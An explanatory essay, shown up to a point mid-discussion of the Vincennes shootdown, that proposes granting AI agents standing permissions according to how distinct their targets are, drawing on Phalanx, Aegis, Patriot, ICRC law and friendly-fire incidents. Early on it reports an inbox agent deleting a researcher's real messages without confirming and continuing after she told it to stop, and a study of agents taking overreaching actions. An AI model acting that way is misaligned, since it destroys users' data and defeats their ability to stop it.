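# Granting AI agents autonomy according to how clearly their targets can be identified

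## What would it mean to grant autonomy by target class?

AI agents are software systems that use an AI model to carry out tasks for people, such as sorting files, answering messages, making payments and deleting things. Whoever runs an agent has to decide which of these actions it may take without a person's approval. One way is to let the agent act alone on targets that it can hardly mistake for anything else and have it ask about the rest. The idea has a military precedent. For decades navies have carried guns such as the American Phalanx, which can shoot down an incoming missile without a human decision for each shot. One explanation for how calmly people accept such guns is that little else in the sky resembles an incoming missile.

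Suppose a company runs two agents, one that deletes files matching known malware byte for byte and one that closes customer accounts that look suspicious. Most managers would probably let the malware agent act alone but want a person to check the account agent's work. The agents differ in how they identify their targets. A legitimate file will almost never match an entry on the malware list unless somebody put it there by mistake, but a login from a new country could come from a thief or from a customer on holiday. The size of the possible damage doesn't obviously explain the managers' preference, since deleting the wrong file can halt a production line, while the company can usually reopen an account the same afternoon.

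### The terms, worked through an inbox

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two companies' definitions. OpenAI's covers systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's depends on whether the model directs its own process and tool use. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses a broad common core that is adequate for most purposes: software that contains one or more AI models, operates in some environment and takes actions there.

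An everyday example is an agent that tidies an email inbox. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent started deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and continued when she told it to stop. Nothing enforced her instruction to confirm. A permission is authority to take some action, and the software around the agent ought to block any action outside it. A standing permission is authority to act on a whole class of targets without asking a person each time.

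Suppose someone wants an AI agent to clear her inbox of old one-time login codes, which stop working after a few minutes, and newsletters she no longer reads. Expired codes and unwanted newsletters are each a target class, meaning a kind of object that an action acts on. A proper target is an object that the agent has both the job and the right to act against, such as a login code from last March. Protected objects are everything the agent must leave alone, such as her landlord's letters or the newsletter from her daughter's school.

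The agent can't directly observe whether a message is unwanted. It works from a target profile, the machine-readable conditions that trigger the action, such as a subject line that contains "login code" and a message more than a day old. The term comes from the debate on weapons. *Target profiles* (2019), by Article 36, a British group that scrutinises weapons, uses landmines to show how much a profile can differ from what the designers intended. Designers intend anti-personnel mines for people, but a common profile is anything that presses on the mine with more than 10 kilograms, which includes many animals. An anti-vehicle mine needs more than 150 kilograms, so fewer things set it off by accident.

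A target profile can produce two kinds of error. A false positive is a protected object that the system acts against. For example, an agent assigned to delete login codes might also delete a bank's warning about login code fraud because the subject line fits the profile. A false negative is a proper target that the system misses, such as a login code whose subject line is in Portuguese. Article 36 points out that tightening a profile tends to reduce false positives but increase false negatives.

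How bad that trade is depends on separability, which is how little proper targets and protected objects overlap in the features the system can observe. The agent can tell expired codes from the landlord's letters by their sender, format and age. But it may be unable to tell a newsletter the owner has given up on from one she is saving for Sunday.

### The proposal

Stated exactly, the proposal is that the more cleanly a task's proper targets separate from protected objects, the less often the agent must ask.

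The agent's autonomy decreases as the overlap grows. It gets standing permission when the overlap is close to zero, as with expired codes, and asks every time when the overlap is large, as with newsletters. In between, it might act on the clear cases and ask about the borderline ones. Permission applies to a target class as a particular system observes it, so a better model or a change in the incoming mail can widen or narrow the permission. Defining "cleanly" numerically requires some calculations about errors and some conditions on the target class, such as how easily somebody could fake a member of it. This approach accounts only for how often the agent errs, but anyone deploying an agent will also care how much harm each error does.

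### Capability, tools and harm

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent shouldn't get more autonomy simply because its model has improved. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, so someone chooses how much autonomy an agent has. *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics* (2025) similarly distinguishes autonomy as a capability from autonomy as a right that someone grants. Feng and colleagues describe five levels of autonomy, each named for the role left to the user. They illustrate the levels with an agent that researches an economic report, but the same levels apply to an agent that handles an inbox.

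| Level | User's role | The inbox agent at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The owner does the sorting, and the agent helps when she asks |
| 2 | Collaborator | Owner and agent split the work, and she can take over any part of it |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the sorting, and asks for her preferences along the way |
| 4 | Approver | The agent sorts alone, and stops only when stuck or before an action that needs her sign-off |
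| 5 | Observer | The agent sorts alone; she can read a log and switch it off |

A highly capable agent has a low level of autonomy in this table if it must consult its user before every action, while a weak agent can run alone on simple, well-scoped work. Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body could certify the highest level at which a given agent may operate in a given environment. Granting autonomy by target class would set separate levels within that environment. One agent could work at close to Level 5 on expired codes and at Level 3 on newsletters in the same inbox. Feng and colleagues also leave open how a Level 4 agent can know when to seek approval, since it is hard to tell reliably which actions are consequential. Sorting targets into classes beforehand would answer part of that question.

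Capability still matters indirectly, because separability depends on what the system can observe. A stronger model might notice that the owner hasn't opened a certain newsletter since spring, but it still can't tell whether she intends to.

Many existing controls limit what an agent can reach. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, a 2026 survey, found 16 production systems that let people set which tools, files, networks or execution environments an agent may touch, and other schemes set new permissions for each task. These limits are useful, but permission to use a deletion tool covers a letter from the landlord as well as a login code. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), which describes a platform for scientific computing, comes a little nearer to sorting by target, using the folder as a rough target profile. Its agents may edit files in the user's own project folders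 without asking, but must ask before writing anywhere else in the home directory.

The other approach is to let the agent act alone when little can go wrong. Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point in 2026, would tie a military system's autonomy to how critical its target is. The system would act freely when the stakes are low and reversible, and a human would decide on strikes that risk irreversible harm. But the stakes of an action often don't match how clearly its target can be identified. An agent will constantly archive the wrong newsletter, which is a trivial error, while intercepting a missile is about as grave as an action gets and may involve very little doubt about the target. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) gives a small example from software. Its test set counts a rehearsal run and two attempts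 to restart nonexistent services as unauthorised because of their targets, although none of the three changed anything.

Yan's experiment bears on sorting by consequence. Its 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. Some participants approved each action, some had a model review the actions, and some set one standing rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information. The standing rules blocked the least overreach, 20.1 percentage points less than action-by-action approval and 14.5 points less than model review.

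The categories may be part of the reason. Spending, sending and deleting each covered some actions the user had requested and some that nobody had, so "allow" would let overreach through and "never" would block legitimate work. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which seems sensible, but they then said yes too readily. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under standing rules, a person had approved 133. Categories that separate proper targets from protected objects would let people choose "allow" or "never" with more confidence, though Yan didn't test that.

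The same experiment casts some doubt on the argument that standing permissions lead people to answer questions more carefully by asking them fewer. Participants with standing rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts, against 18 for those asked to approve every action, yet they approved overreach at a higher rate. Fatigue might still matter over hundreds of prompts, since eighteen is few and the arrangements differed in other ways too, but the case for the proposal should not depend on it.

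### Where the idea comes from

An early proposal to grant autonomy by target class appears in a 2006 slide presentation, *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems*, by John Canning, an engineer at the US Naval Surface Warfare Center. Canning proposed to "let the machines target other machines" and leave the targeting of people to people, with a dial to switch between levels of autonomy. He argued that large numbers of armed robots would be too costly if each needed its own operator. As precedent, he cited weapons already in service, including Phalanx and the Aegis warship system, which target a weapon or its projectile rather than the person using it. His proposal classifies targets by whether they are things or people, rather than by how clearly they can be identified. A cruise ship and a warship are both things, for example, and Canning asks in his slides how a machine would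 tell them apart.

In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2016) accepts that autonomous weapons can't reliably pick out legitimate targets in a crowded city, but argues that the problem is far more tractable in restricted settings. For example, few civilians own submarines, and tanks have distinctive outlines and radar and infrared signatures. He acknowledges that even a warship can be hard to judge, since one holed below the waterline, with all hands busy keeping it afloat, is no longer a threat but may have the same radar profile as one that is. He still supports a ban because he thinks such weapons fail to respect the humanity of the enemy, however well they distinguish legitimate targets.

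The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) draws a related distinction in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). It separates objects that are military targets by nature, such as warships, from civilian objects that become targets because of how they are being used at the time. The ICRC recommends a treaty that would restrict autonomous weapons to targets by nature. A weapon set to recognise a type of enemy submarine is unlikely to fire on a merchant ship, but one set to recognise utility trucks that soldiers have taken over may well fire on civilians fleeing in similar trucks. Malware is more or less a target by nature, while a customer account becomes a target only through what somebody does with it.

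*Machines Under Command*, an opinion piece in The American Mind, is probably the closest published statement of the rule. It starts from the three orders that American air defence crews already use: "weapons hold" (fire only in self-defence or on a specific order), "weapons tight" (fire only at targets positively identified as hostile) and "weapons free" (fire at anything not positively identified as friendly). It proposes that the order a commander may give an autonomous system should depend on "the discrimination difficulty of its operating environment", so that a system could have wide latitude against warships in the Taiwan Strait and none in central Tehran. The piece argues from these two examples and offers no data on error rates.

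Nobody appears to have published the same rule for AI agents. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and compared them with five commercial agents. They sorted the systems by how users state a policy, how the software derives its internal rules and how it enforces them. None of their categories covers how clearly a target can be identified. The literature grows every month, so a direct proposal may still exist.

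### Two claims to test

The case for carrying the rule from weapons to software rests on a historical claim and a claim about transfer.

The historical claim is that people tolerate weapons like Phalanx because their targets are distinctive. It is fairly clear that people do tolerate them. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) notes that most navies use close-in guns to intercept missiles, and *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the American AI policy group ARI, observes that such systems have been in the field for decades while politicians and lawyers debated autonomous weapons as a thing of the future. The reason for the tolerance is much less clear. According to the ICRC, most autonomous weapons operate where civilians are absent or kept out, many are fixed in place, and almost all have a human supervisor who can intervene. Any of these conditions could explain the tolerance,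 and they tend to occur together. Landmines don't settle the question either. Their target profiles are crude, which fits the historical claim, but Canning blames the outcry over anti-personnel mines on their staying lethal for decades.

The transfer claim is that the principle still works when the targets are files, payments and posts. Software is easier in one respect, because files can be matched byte for byte and radar never gives a match that good, but it is harder in others. An attacker can easily change a file's appearance, and whether a payment is fraudulent often depends on what the payer intended, which no sensor records. The transfer claim and the claim about why Phalanx is tolerated can also fail separately. If Phalanx turned out to be tolerated because it is supervised, the rule might still suit an inbox, but it would have to be justified with evidence from software rather than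 the navy's record.

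## Why are Phalanx and Aegis allowed to fire without a human decision?

Phalanx and Aegis protect warships from missiles, and both can fire without anyone approving the shot. Phalanx is a gun that covers roughly the mile around a ship. Aegis, the combat system of American destroyers and cruisers, links radar and computers to missiles with a range of more than a hundred kilometres. In most of its modes, a sailor has to start each launch.

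### How Phalanx works

The US Navy has had Phalanx at sea since 1980. Its radars, computer and six-barrelled 20-millimetre gun share a single mount, so it can work even if the ship's other sensors fail. An engagement runs like this:

1. A search radar sweeps the air around the ship and measures the range, direction and speed of each contact.
2. The computer drops contacts that are moving away. For the rest, it works out whether the present course leads to the ship, or whether the contact could still turn and hit it.
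3. The computer compares the contact's speed with a minimum and a maximum, which the crew can adjust within limits. It ignores anything slower or faster.
4. A second radar locks on to a contact that has passed these checks, and the gun swings to point at where the contact will be.
5. In automatic mode the gun fires once the contact comes within range. In manual mode the system signals that it has a target, and an operator presses the button.
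6. The radar follows the bullets as well as the missile, and the computer corrects the aim while the gun is firing. When the missile breaks up or stops being a threat, the gun stops and the search starts again.

The automatic mode exists because a crew has so little time to react. If the radar picks up a missile six kilometres out, flying at 300 metres a second (a little under the speed of sound), the missile will hit the ship 20 seconds later. It will be inside the gun's effective range of about 1.5 kilometres for only the last five seconds. A sailor could press a button in that time but couldn't check much first, and several missiles arriving together would make even pressing the button difficult.

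Phalanx cannot tell friend from foe. Many military aircraft carry a transponder that answers a coded radio query, a system known as identification friend or foe (IFF), but Phalanx doesn't use it. Its target profile is roughly "anything within a certain band of speeds, on a path that could hit this ship", and it doesn't recognise missiles specifically. A friendly jet making a fast, low pass straight at the ship would fit this profile, but an airliner crossing ten kilometres overhead would not, because it is out of range and isn't going to hit the ship. The crew therefore has to hold the gun's fire when friendly aircraft are due to come close.

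Phalanx can distinguish a missile from other objects mostly by where it is and where it is going. Very few harmless things fly fast and low towards a warship at sea, but many aircraft at an air show could fit the same profile. The usual explanation, that a missile is hard to mistake for anything else, therefore needs some correction.

The newer version of Phalanx, Block 1B, also has an infrared camera so that an operator can look at small boats and slow aircraft before firing. A speedboat full of explosives can follow the same course at the same speed as one full of fishermen, and the radar measurements that are enough to identify a missile can't tell them apart. Boats are also slower than missiles, which gives the operator time to look.

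### How Aegis differs

Aegis has far more information than Phalanx but a harder job. Its main radar can track more than a hundred objects at once, and the system combines their tracks with IFF replies and reports from other ships and aircraft. But at a hundred kilometres the sky also contains airliners, friendly patrol planes and aircraft from neutral countries. Most of them aren't flying straight at the ship or straight away from it, which would make them easier to identify. A missing IFF reply doesn't prove that an aircraft is hostile, because a friendly aircraft may have a faulty transponder and a civilian one doesn't carry the military codes.

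The crew sets in advance how Aegis treats different kinds of contact, using "if, then" rules that the Navy calls doctrine statements. For instance, if a contact is within a set distance, below a set height and above a set speed, and has not identified itself as friendly, the system might alert the crew, prepare a shot or fire. The crew can combine conditions in many ways and switch the statements on or off as the situation changes.

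Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, describes four Aegis modes in his book *Army of None* (2018). In manual mode, people direct each engagement. Semi-Auto automates part of the engagement and Auto SM automates more, but in both a person must still act before a missile leaves the ship. Only the fourth mode, Auto-Special, lets Aegis fire by itself at whatever meets the conditions. The crew can stop a shot in this mode but doesn't have to approve one. A physical switch can also prevent any launch.

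In Auto-Special, the crew makes its main decision before the missile appears. It decides which class of contact the system may fire at and within what area, then watches. This is effectively a standing permission. On the same ship, the system can have broad permission to fire at sea-skimming missiles and none to fire at aircraft, similar to the permissions the inbox agent would have for expired login codes and newsletters. Navies keep the automatic mode for the attacks they fear most, when missiles are too fast or too numerous for people to handle one at a time.

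### The American rules

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012, and the Pentagon last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The updated version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". A weapon still counts as autonomous if a supervisor can override it. Phalanx in automatic mode and Aegis in Auto-Special therefore both meet the definition.

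Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before they enter service. The directive exempts some uses from this review. The exemption that fits Phalanx covers operator-supervised weapons that engage "materiel targets for local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". A saturation attack sends more missiles than the defenders can deal with individually. The weapon must be defending a base or vessel with people in it, and the operator must be able to stop it before the damage becomes unacceptable. A separate exemption covers defending drones and other uncrewed vehicles on operations.

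"Materiel" means equipment, so the exemption doesn't cover a weapon that selects people as targets. The 2012 version expressly excluded the selection of humans. The senior officials must review such a weapon and may approve it, although people often describe the rule as a ban. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 update, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

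The exemption requires supervision, a material target, a defensive purpose and an urgent or overwhelming attack. It doesn't require the target to be easy to identify, which matters for the historical claim about Phalanx. The drafters may have assumed that a material target in such an attack would nearly always be obvious, but they didn't write that down. They also didn't define "local", which matters little for a gun with a range of a mile but more for a missile with a range of a hundred miles.

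The directive does address identification elsewhere. Every autonomous weapon must go through realistic tests against opponents who adapt, and the directive lists decoys and spoofing (feeding a sensor false signals) among the causes of failure. For weapons that need the senior review, officials must check that the design and planned use take account of "risks to non-targets". The directive also allows for some remaining risk. Under it, minimising failures doesn't mean "never engaging targets", since a weapon that never fires has no false positives but is useless.

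Two provisions come closer to granting autonomy by target class. One is the directive's distinction between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. If an operator chooses a particular flight of enemy aircraft and the weapon attacks only that flight, the weapon is semi-autonomous. If the operator names only a type of target, such as a model of tank, the weapon is autonomous, because the operator hasn't chosen a particular tank. By that standard, giving an AI agent permission to delete all expired login codes grants it autonomy, while ticking forty messages and pressing "delete" does not.

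The other provision requires a weapon that has passed the senior review to be reviewed again if its intended targets, its operating environment or the countermeasures it is likely to meet change substantially. The approval therefore covers the weapon only for particular targets in a particular setting. An agent's permission would need similar limits, because a profile that works on one company's mail may fail on another's.

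The directive doesn't apply to software agents, even military ones. It excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities", along with mines and systems that are not weapons. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), Horowitz explained that other policies already govern cyber systems and that the department saw no need to add a cyber requirement. This explanation is bureaucratic and leaves open whether the reasoning behind the exemption for ship defence would hold for a program that deletes malware.

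The directive may soon change. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the memorandum reversed several Biden-era oversight requirements. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, it also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. CSIS wants the new version to treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon in its own right. The deadline passed on September 3, and no replacement appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest available to the public.

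### The Red Cross's argument about stable targets

The ICRC gives a legal reason for its recommendation to restrict autonomous weapons to targets by nature, and that reason doesn't depend on how good the sensors are. Its paper (October 2025, updated March 2026) starts from the definition of a lawful target. Under the law of war, an object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

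Three of those four routes depend on circumstances. The ICRC gives the examples of a hill, which can matter because of its location, a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross, and a hotel where troops are staying. The hotel becomes a civilian object again when the troops leave. Warships, tanks, fighter jets, military radars and weapons contribute to military action by their nature, and do so most of the time during a war.

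This matters for autonomous weapons because time passes between activation and strike. A soldier who aims at a truck can judge that truck, but a commander who activates an autonomous weapon has to judge in advance every strike it might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, without knowing which objects will trigger it. The ICRC argues that a commander can do this only for targets whose legal status is likely to stay the same between activation and strike. If the army requisitions a civilian truck in the morning and returns it at noon, a weapon activated at eleven may destroy the truck while it is a lawful target or after it is back in civilian use.

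The ICRC adds a second reason, that targets by nature are usually much easier to recognise. Its contrast between submarines and requisitioned trucks illustrates both reasons. An enemy submarine is easy to tell from a merchant ship, and it will still be a warship tomorrow. A truck requisitioned by soldiers looks like any other truck and is a target only while they are using it. A better camera might help with recognition by spotting uniforms in the cab, but the truck's use could still change after the commander's decision.

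That makes stability a separate requirement from separability. A system could identify a class of targets perfectly one day and get it wrong the next because the targets had changed. Expired login codes are stable because they never become valid again, but a customer account taken over by a thief is not, since the customer may have recovered it.

The ICRC acknowledges some of the argument's limits. The argument is only that targets by nature carry a lower risk. Destroying even a tank has to offer a definite military advantage at the time of the strike, and a warship that is sinking, Sparrow's example, can stop being a threat while looking the same on radar. In the ICRC's view, it would also be unlawful to send an autonomous weapon after military troop carriers where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it. The ICRC therefore calls for more than restrictions on target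 type. It also wants limits on the duration, area and scale of such weapons' use, effective supervision, and a requirement that they be used only where civilians are absent.

The ICRC recommends a complete ban on autonomous weapons that target people, partly because a person's status is hard to recognize and can change quickly. A sensor may not be able to distinguish a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender from one about to shoulder it, and a person can go from lawful target to protected casualty within seconds. Others object on moral grounds to targeting people by profile, however accurate the profile is.

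### What the Geneva conference decided

None of these recommendations is binding. States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that bans blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, and the legal news service Jurist reported that opposition from the United States, Russia and others blocked a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty at the November 2026 review conference in Geneva. Instead, on November 21, the conference gave its group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to work out an "international instrument". The states will decide afterwards whether to make it binding.

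The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia said existing law already covers the technology. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the compromise a significant step forward, but the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate.

Jurist's account mentions no agreed limit on types of target, and the experts have yet to draft the substantive provisions. Their 2023 report did say that states should, "when necessary", limit the types of targets a system can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation. This is much weaker than the ICRC's proposal, because it lets each state decide when a limit is necessary and doesn't restrict any state to targets that are military objectives by nature. The next two years will show whether members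 can agree on the ICRC's version, which any one of them can block.

### Rival explanations for the tolerance

Phalanx has many reassuring features besides a distinctive target. It usually operates far from civilians, it has a short range, it defends rather than attacks, it shoots at objects, a crew supervises it, and there is no time for a human to make each decision. Weapons with only some of these features are better evidence of which ones people care about.

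| Weapon | What sets it off | Distinctive target? | Civilians usually absent? | Can a person stop it in time? | Reception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx at sea | A fast object on course to hit the ship | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Little controversy |
| Trophy, an Israeli system that protects tanks | An incoming rocket or missile | Yes | No | Hardly ever | Little controversy |
| Harpy, an Israeli drone that dives on radars | Radar emissions | Yes, but not its surroundings | Not necessarily | No, in the original version | Several buyers; critics often cite it as a warning |
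| SGR-A1, a South Korean border sentry gun | A person in a closed zone | No | Yes | Yes | Wide criticism |
| Anti-personnel mine | Pressure, often from a foot | No | No | No | Banned by treaty in 1997, though not all states joined |

Trophy suggests that neither empty surroundings nor live supervision is essential for letting a weapon fire without a human decision. It has to stop a rocket within a fraction of a second, so nobody can approve or cancel the individual shot, and Israeli tanks have used it in the built-up streets of Gaza. Nearby civilians still change what an army has to do. When the US Army took a land version of Phalanx to Iraq to shoot down rockets and mortar shells, it used ammunition that destroys itself in flight, because rounds that missed would otherwise have fallen on the people below. Better target identification would not have removed this danger, because a gun can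 miss even a correctly identified target.

The sentry gun has most of the features that are supposed to explain why Phalanx and Aegis are tolerated. It stands in a fixed place, on a border strip that civilians may not enter, and it has a defensive purpose and a human supervisor. Reports that it had an automatic mode still drew heavy criticism, even though its manufacturer said that a person had to approve each shot. Its targets are people rather than objects, and people are both morally special and unusually hard to classify, so the case doesn't show which of these two differences matters more.

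The ICRC is far more alarmed by the prospect of autonomous weapons that hunt for requisitioned trucks than by weapons that hunt for submarines. Trucks and submarines are both objects, so Canning's rule that machines should target machines, as he stated it, would permit both weapons. The trucks' resemblance to civilian trucks must be part of why they cause more concern.

Harpy shows that a distinctive target isn't enough either. It attacks military radars, which are targets by nature and emit a signal that little else imitates. But it is an offensive weapon, searches a wide area for hours, and in its original version could not be called back. It also can't detect whether a radar is next to a hospital. Several countries bought it, but it has never been accepted as easily as Phalanx.

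Reaction time is probably the explanation military writers give most often. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2015), Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries with supervised defensive systems for attacks that come too quickly for people to handle shot by shot. Failing to stop a missile can be deadly. In 1982 a single Exocet killed 20 sailors aboard the British destroyer HMS Sheffield. Urgency explains why a navy wants automatic fire, but it doesn't make that fire more accurate. A border guard facing a gunman also has only seconds, yet few people conclude that the border should have a gun that fires by itself.

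Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts question whether the tolerance of these systems deserves much weight. In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), a study of air defence systems, they argue that decades of automation have gradually reduced operators to a minimal role, without much public debate about whether that was acceptable. To exercise real control, they say, operators need to understand how the system works, know the situation around it and have the chance to question its output. Crews often lack one or more of these. On this view, people tolerate Phalanx because it was introduced early and with little debate, so its long service doesn't show that anyone thought the principle through.

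Their criticism is strongest against the explanation that these weapons are allowed because humans supervise them. If supervisors have a few seconds and no independent information, they can't be catching many mistakes. People might still accept the weapons because they believe somebody is in charge, but that would only explain the tolerance, not justify it. The criticism is weaker against the explanation that the targets are distinctive, because that depends on what flies near a warship, not on what the public has noticed. However, air defences have shot down the wrong aircraft several times, so the targets are not always distinctive.

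Some of the rival explanations, such as short range, an empty sea and a defensive purpose, belong to the same explanation because these features make the target easier to identify. At short range over an empty sea, there are few protected objects that could be mistaken for a missile. A defensive purpose helps because an attacking missile has to fly towards the ship, and Phalanx uses that approach to identify it. A weapon sent out to attack has to find its targets among things that are not coming towards it.

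Supervision, urgency and the fact that no person is the target don't make a missile any easier to identify, but they probably account for a real share of the tolerance for Phalanx and Aegis. Comparing five hand-picked weapons can't show how large that share is. It does suggest that a distinctive target is close to necessary for easy acceptance, but not sufficient. How distinctive a target is also seems to depend on its setting, so a permission modelled on Phalanx would have to specify where and when the agent may act, as well as what it may act against.

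## When have air defences hit the wrong target?

Air defences have shot down an airliner and several friendly aircraft, and once hit a friendly battleship. A machine chose the target and fired in some of these incidents, and a captain gave the order in others. The incidents therefore offer some evidence on whether a human decision prevents mistakes.

| Incident | Intended target | What it fired at | Who decided to fire |
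|---|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | An Iranian F-14 fighter | An airliner with 290 people aboard | The captain |
| USS Jarrett, 1991 | An incoming missile | Radar decoys from USS Missouri | Phalanx, in automatic mode |
| Yugiri, 1996 | A practice target | The American A-6 that was towing it | An officer ordered fire and Phalanx picked the object |
| Patriot, March 2003 | A missile that homes on radar | A British Tornado | The crew, relying on the computer's classification |
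| Patriot, April 2003 | A ballistic missile | An American F/A-18 | Launchers in automatic mode, after an officer made them ready |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Anti-ship cruise missiles | Two American F/A-18s | The captain |
| Kuwait, 2026 | Not yet established | Three American F-15Es | Reportedly one Kuwaiti pilot |

Air defences can hit the wrong target because the conditions in their target profile also fit protected objects, even when every sensor works. A profile that works well elsewhere can also fail in a setting where harmless objects happen to fit it. People can also misread, ignore or fail to pass on information that would have stopped the shot. Most of these incidents involved more than one kind of error.

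### Phalanx in an unusual setting

In June 1996, during an exercise west of Hawaii, an American A-6 attack aircraft was towing a target for the Japanese destroyer Yugiri to shoot at. The ship's Phalanx gun hit the A-6 instead, and both crew members ejected and survived. Investigators concluded that the gunnery officer had ordered fire before the A-6 was out of range. An aircraft and the target it tows fly the same course at the same speed, so a target profile based on course and speed can't distinguish them, and only the timing of the officer's order protected the A-6.

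The other accident happened in combat on 25 February 1991, when Iraq fired two Silkworm anti-ship missiles towards the battleship USS Missouri. Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of metal strips that reflects radar and draws missiles away from a ship. The frigate USS Jarrett was two or three miles away with its Phalanx gun in automatic mode. By the usual account, the gun targeted the chaff and fired a burst, and four rounds hit Missouri without seriously hurting anyone. That account doesn't explain how a drifting cloud passed the gun's speed check. A target profile doesn't include what lies behind the target, so the burst would have endangered Missouri even if a real missile had been in the same place.

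Both accidents involved objects that Phalanx rarely encounters, a tow plane and a decoy cloud. That fits the view that its targets are distinctive in its normal setting. But crews have very rarely fired Phalanx at real missiles, so the small number of accidents is weak evidence of how often it would make mistakes in a long war.

### Patriot and a profile that was too broad

Patriot is an American land-based system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. On 23 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado as it descended towards its base, killing both airmen. The battery's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals and so threatens the battery.

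The profile for anti-radiation missiles combined a certain kind of flight path with the lack of an IFF reply. A British board of inquiry reported in 2004 that this profile was much too broad. It covered the many anti-radiation missiles in use around the world instead of the few that Iraq might have fired, and an aircraft descending to land could fit it. The battery received no IFF reply from the Tornado because it had not loaded the codes for one mode and, the board thought, a fault had probably silenced the aircraft's transponder in another.

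A human crew approved this shot, but they had little to go on except the computer's label. Their communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, which left them without access to the wider air picture. They had about a minute to decide, and their training had focused on recognising generic threats, with little on spotting false alarms. The board thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

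On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of an American F/A-18 over Iraq. The system had reported a ballistic missile, possibly because the radars of neighbouring batteries were interfering with one another. According to Scharre's *Army of None*, an officer told the battery to bring its launchers from standby to ready, but didn't order anyone to fire. The launchers were in automatic mode, so they fired once they were made ready.

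The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a report published in 2005. The system had done well against ballistic missiles, but the panel found that its identification friend or foe (IFF) system performed poorly, that batteries received too little information from other parts of the air defences, and that its largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks. In Iraq the batteries faced few missiles and many friendly aircraft, which flew about 41,000 sorties, so even a very rare mistake was likely to happen eventually. The panel recommended giving operators more control over the system.

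### Vincennes: accurate data and a mistaken crew

More operator control would not have helped on the cruiser USS Vincennes, where the crew was wrong about the important facts, although the computer had recorded them correctly. On the morning of 3 July 1988, Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a regular run to Dubai, took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners shared with fighters, and flew towards the ship. Seven minutes later Captain William Rogers turned the firing key, and two missiles destroyed the airliner.

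The crew of the ship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 believed it was an F-14. They had no formal target profile for an F-14, and judged the contact by its origin, heading, altitude, transponder code and failure to answer their radio calls. In *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), Rear Admiral Fogarty, who led the inquiry, compared the crew's beliefs with the data tapes from the ship's Aegis system.

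| | What the crew believed | What Aegis recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Descending towards the ship | Climbing all the way, to 13,500 feet |
| Transponder | A military code linked to Iranian F-14s | Only an ordinary code, 6760, of the kind airliners use |
| Route | Veering from its route into an attack position | Inside its 20-mile-wide airway, about 3.4 miles from the centre |

The wrong transponder code came from a setting on the equipment. An operator selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, but his set kept reading replies from the area around the airport for almost 90 seconds. The weather was carrying radio signals unusually far that day, and a military aircraft on the ground probably answered. The operator reported an F-14, and nearly everyone accepted the identification. One officer suggested the contact might be a commercial aircraft. According to Cox (2018), in *The Fog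 of War*, another sailor checked the flight schedule but missed Flight 655, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late and the airports were in different time zones.

The mistake about altitude is harder to explain. The ship's large screens couldn't show altitude, and a sailor reading it from a smaller display kept reporting a descent. Fogarty thought the sailor might have read out the aircraft's distance, which was decreasing, as its altitude. Navy medical staff suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts new data to fit what he expects. Cox instead attributes the mistake to the captain asking about the contact by its old track number, which the computer had since given to an American jet that really was descending. Fogarty's team had ruled out a mix-up of tracks on the data link between ships.

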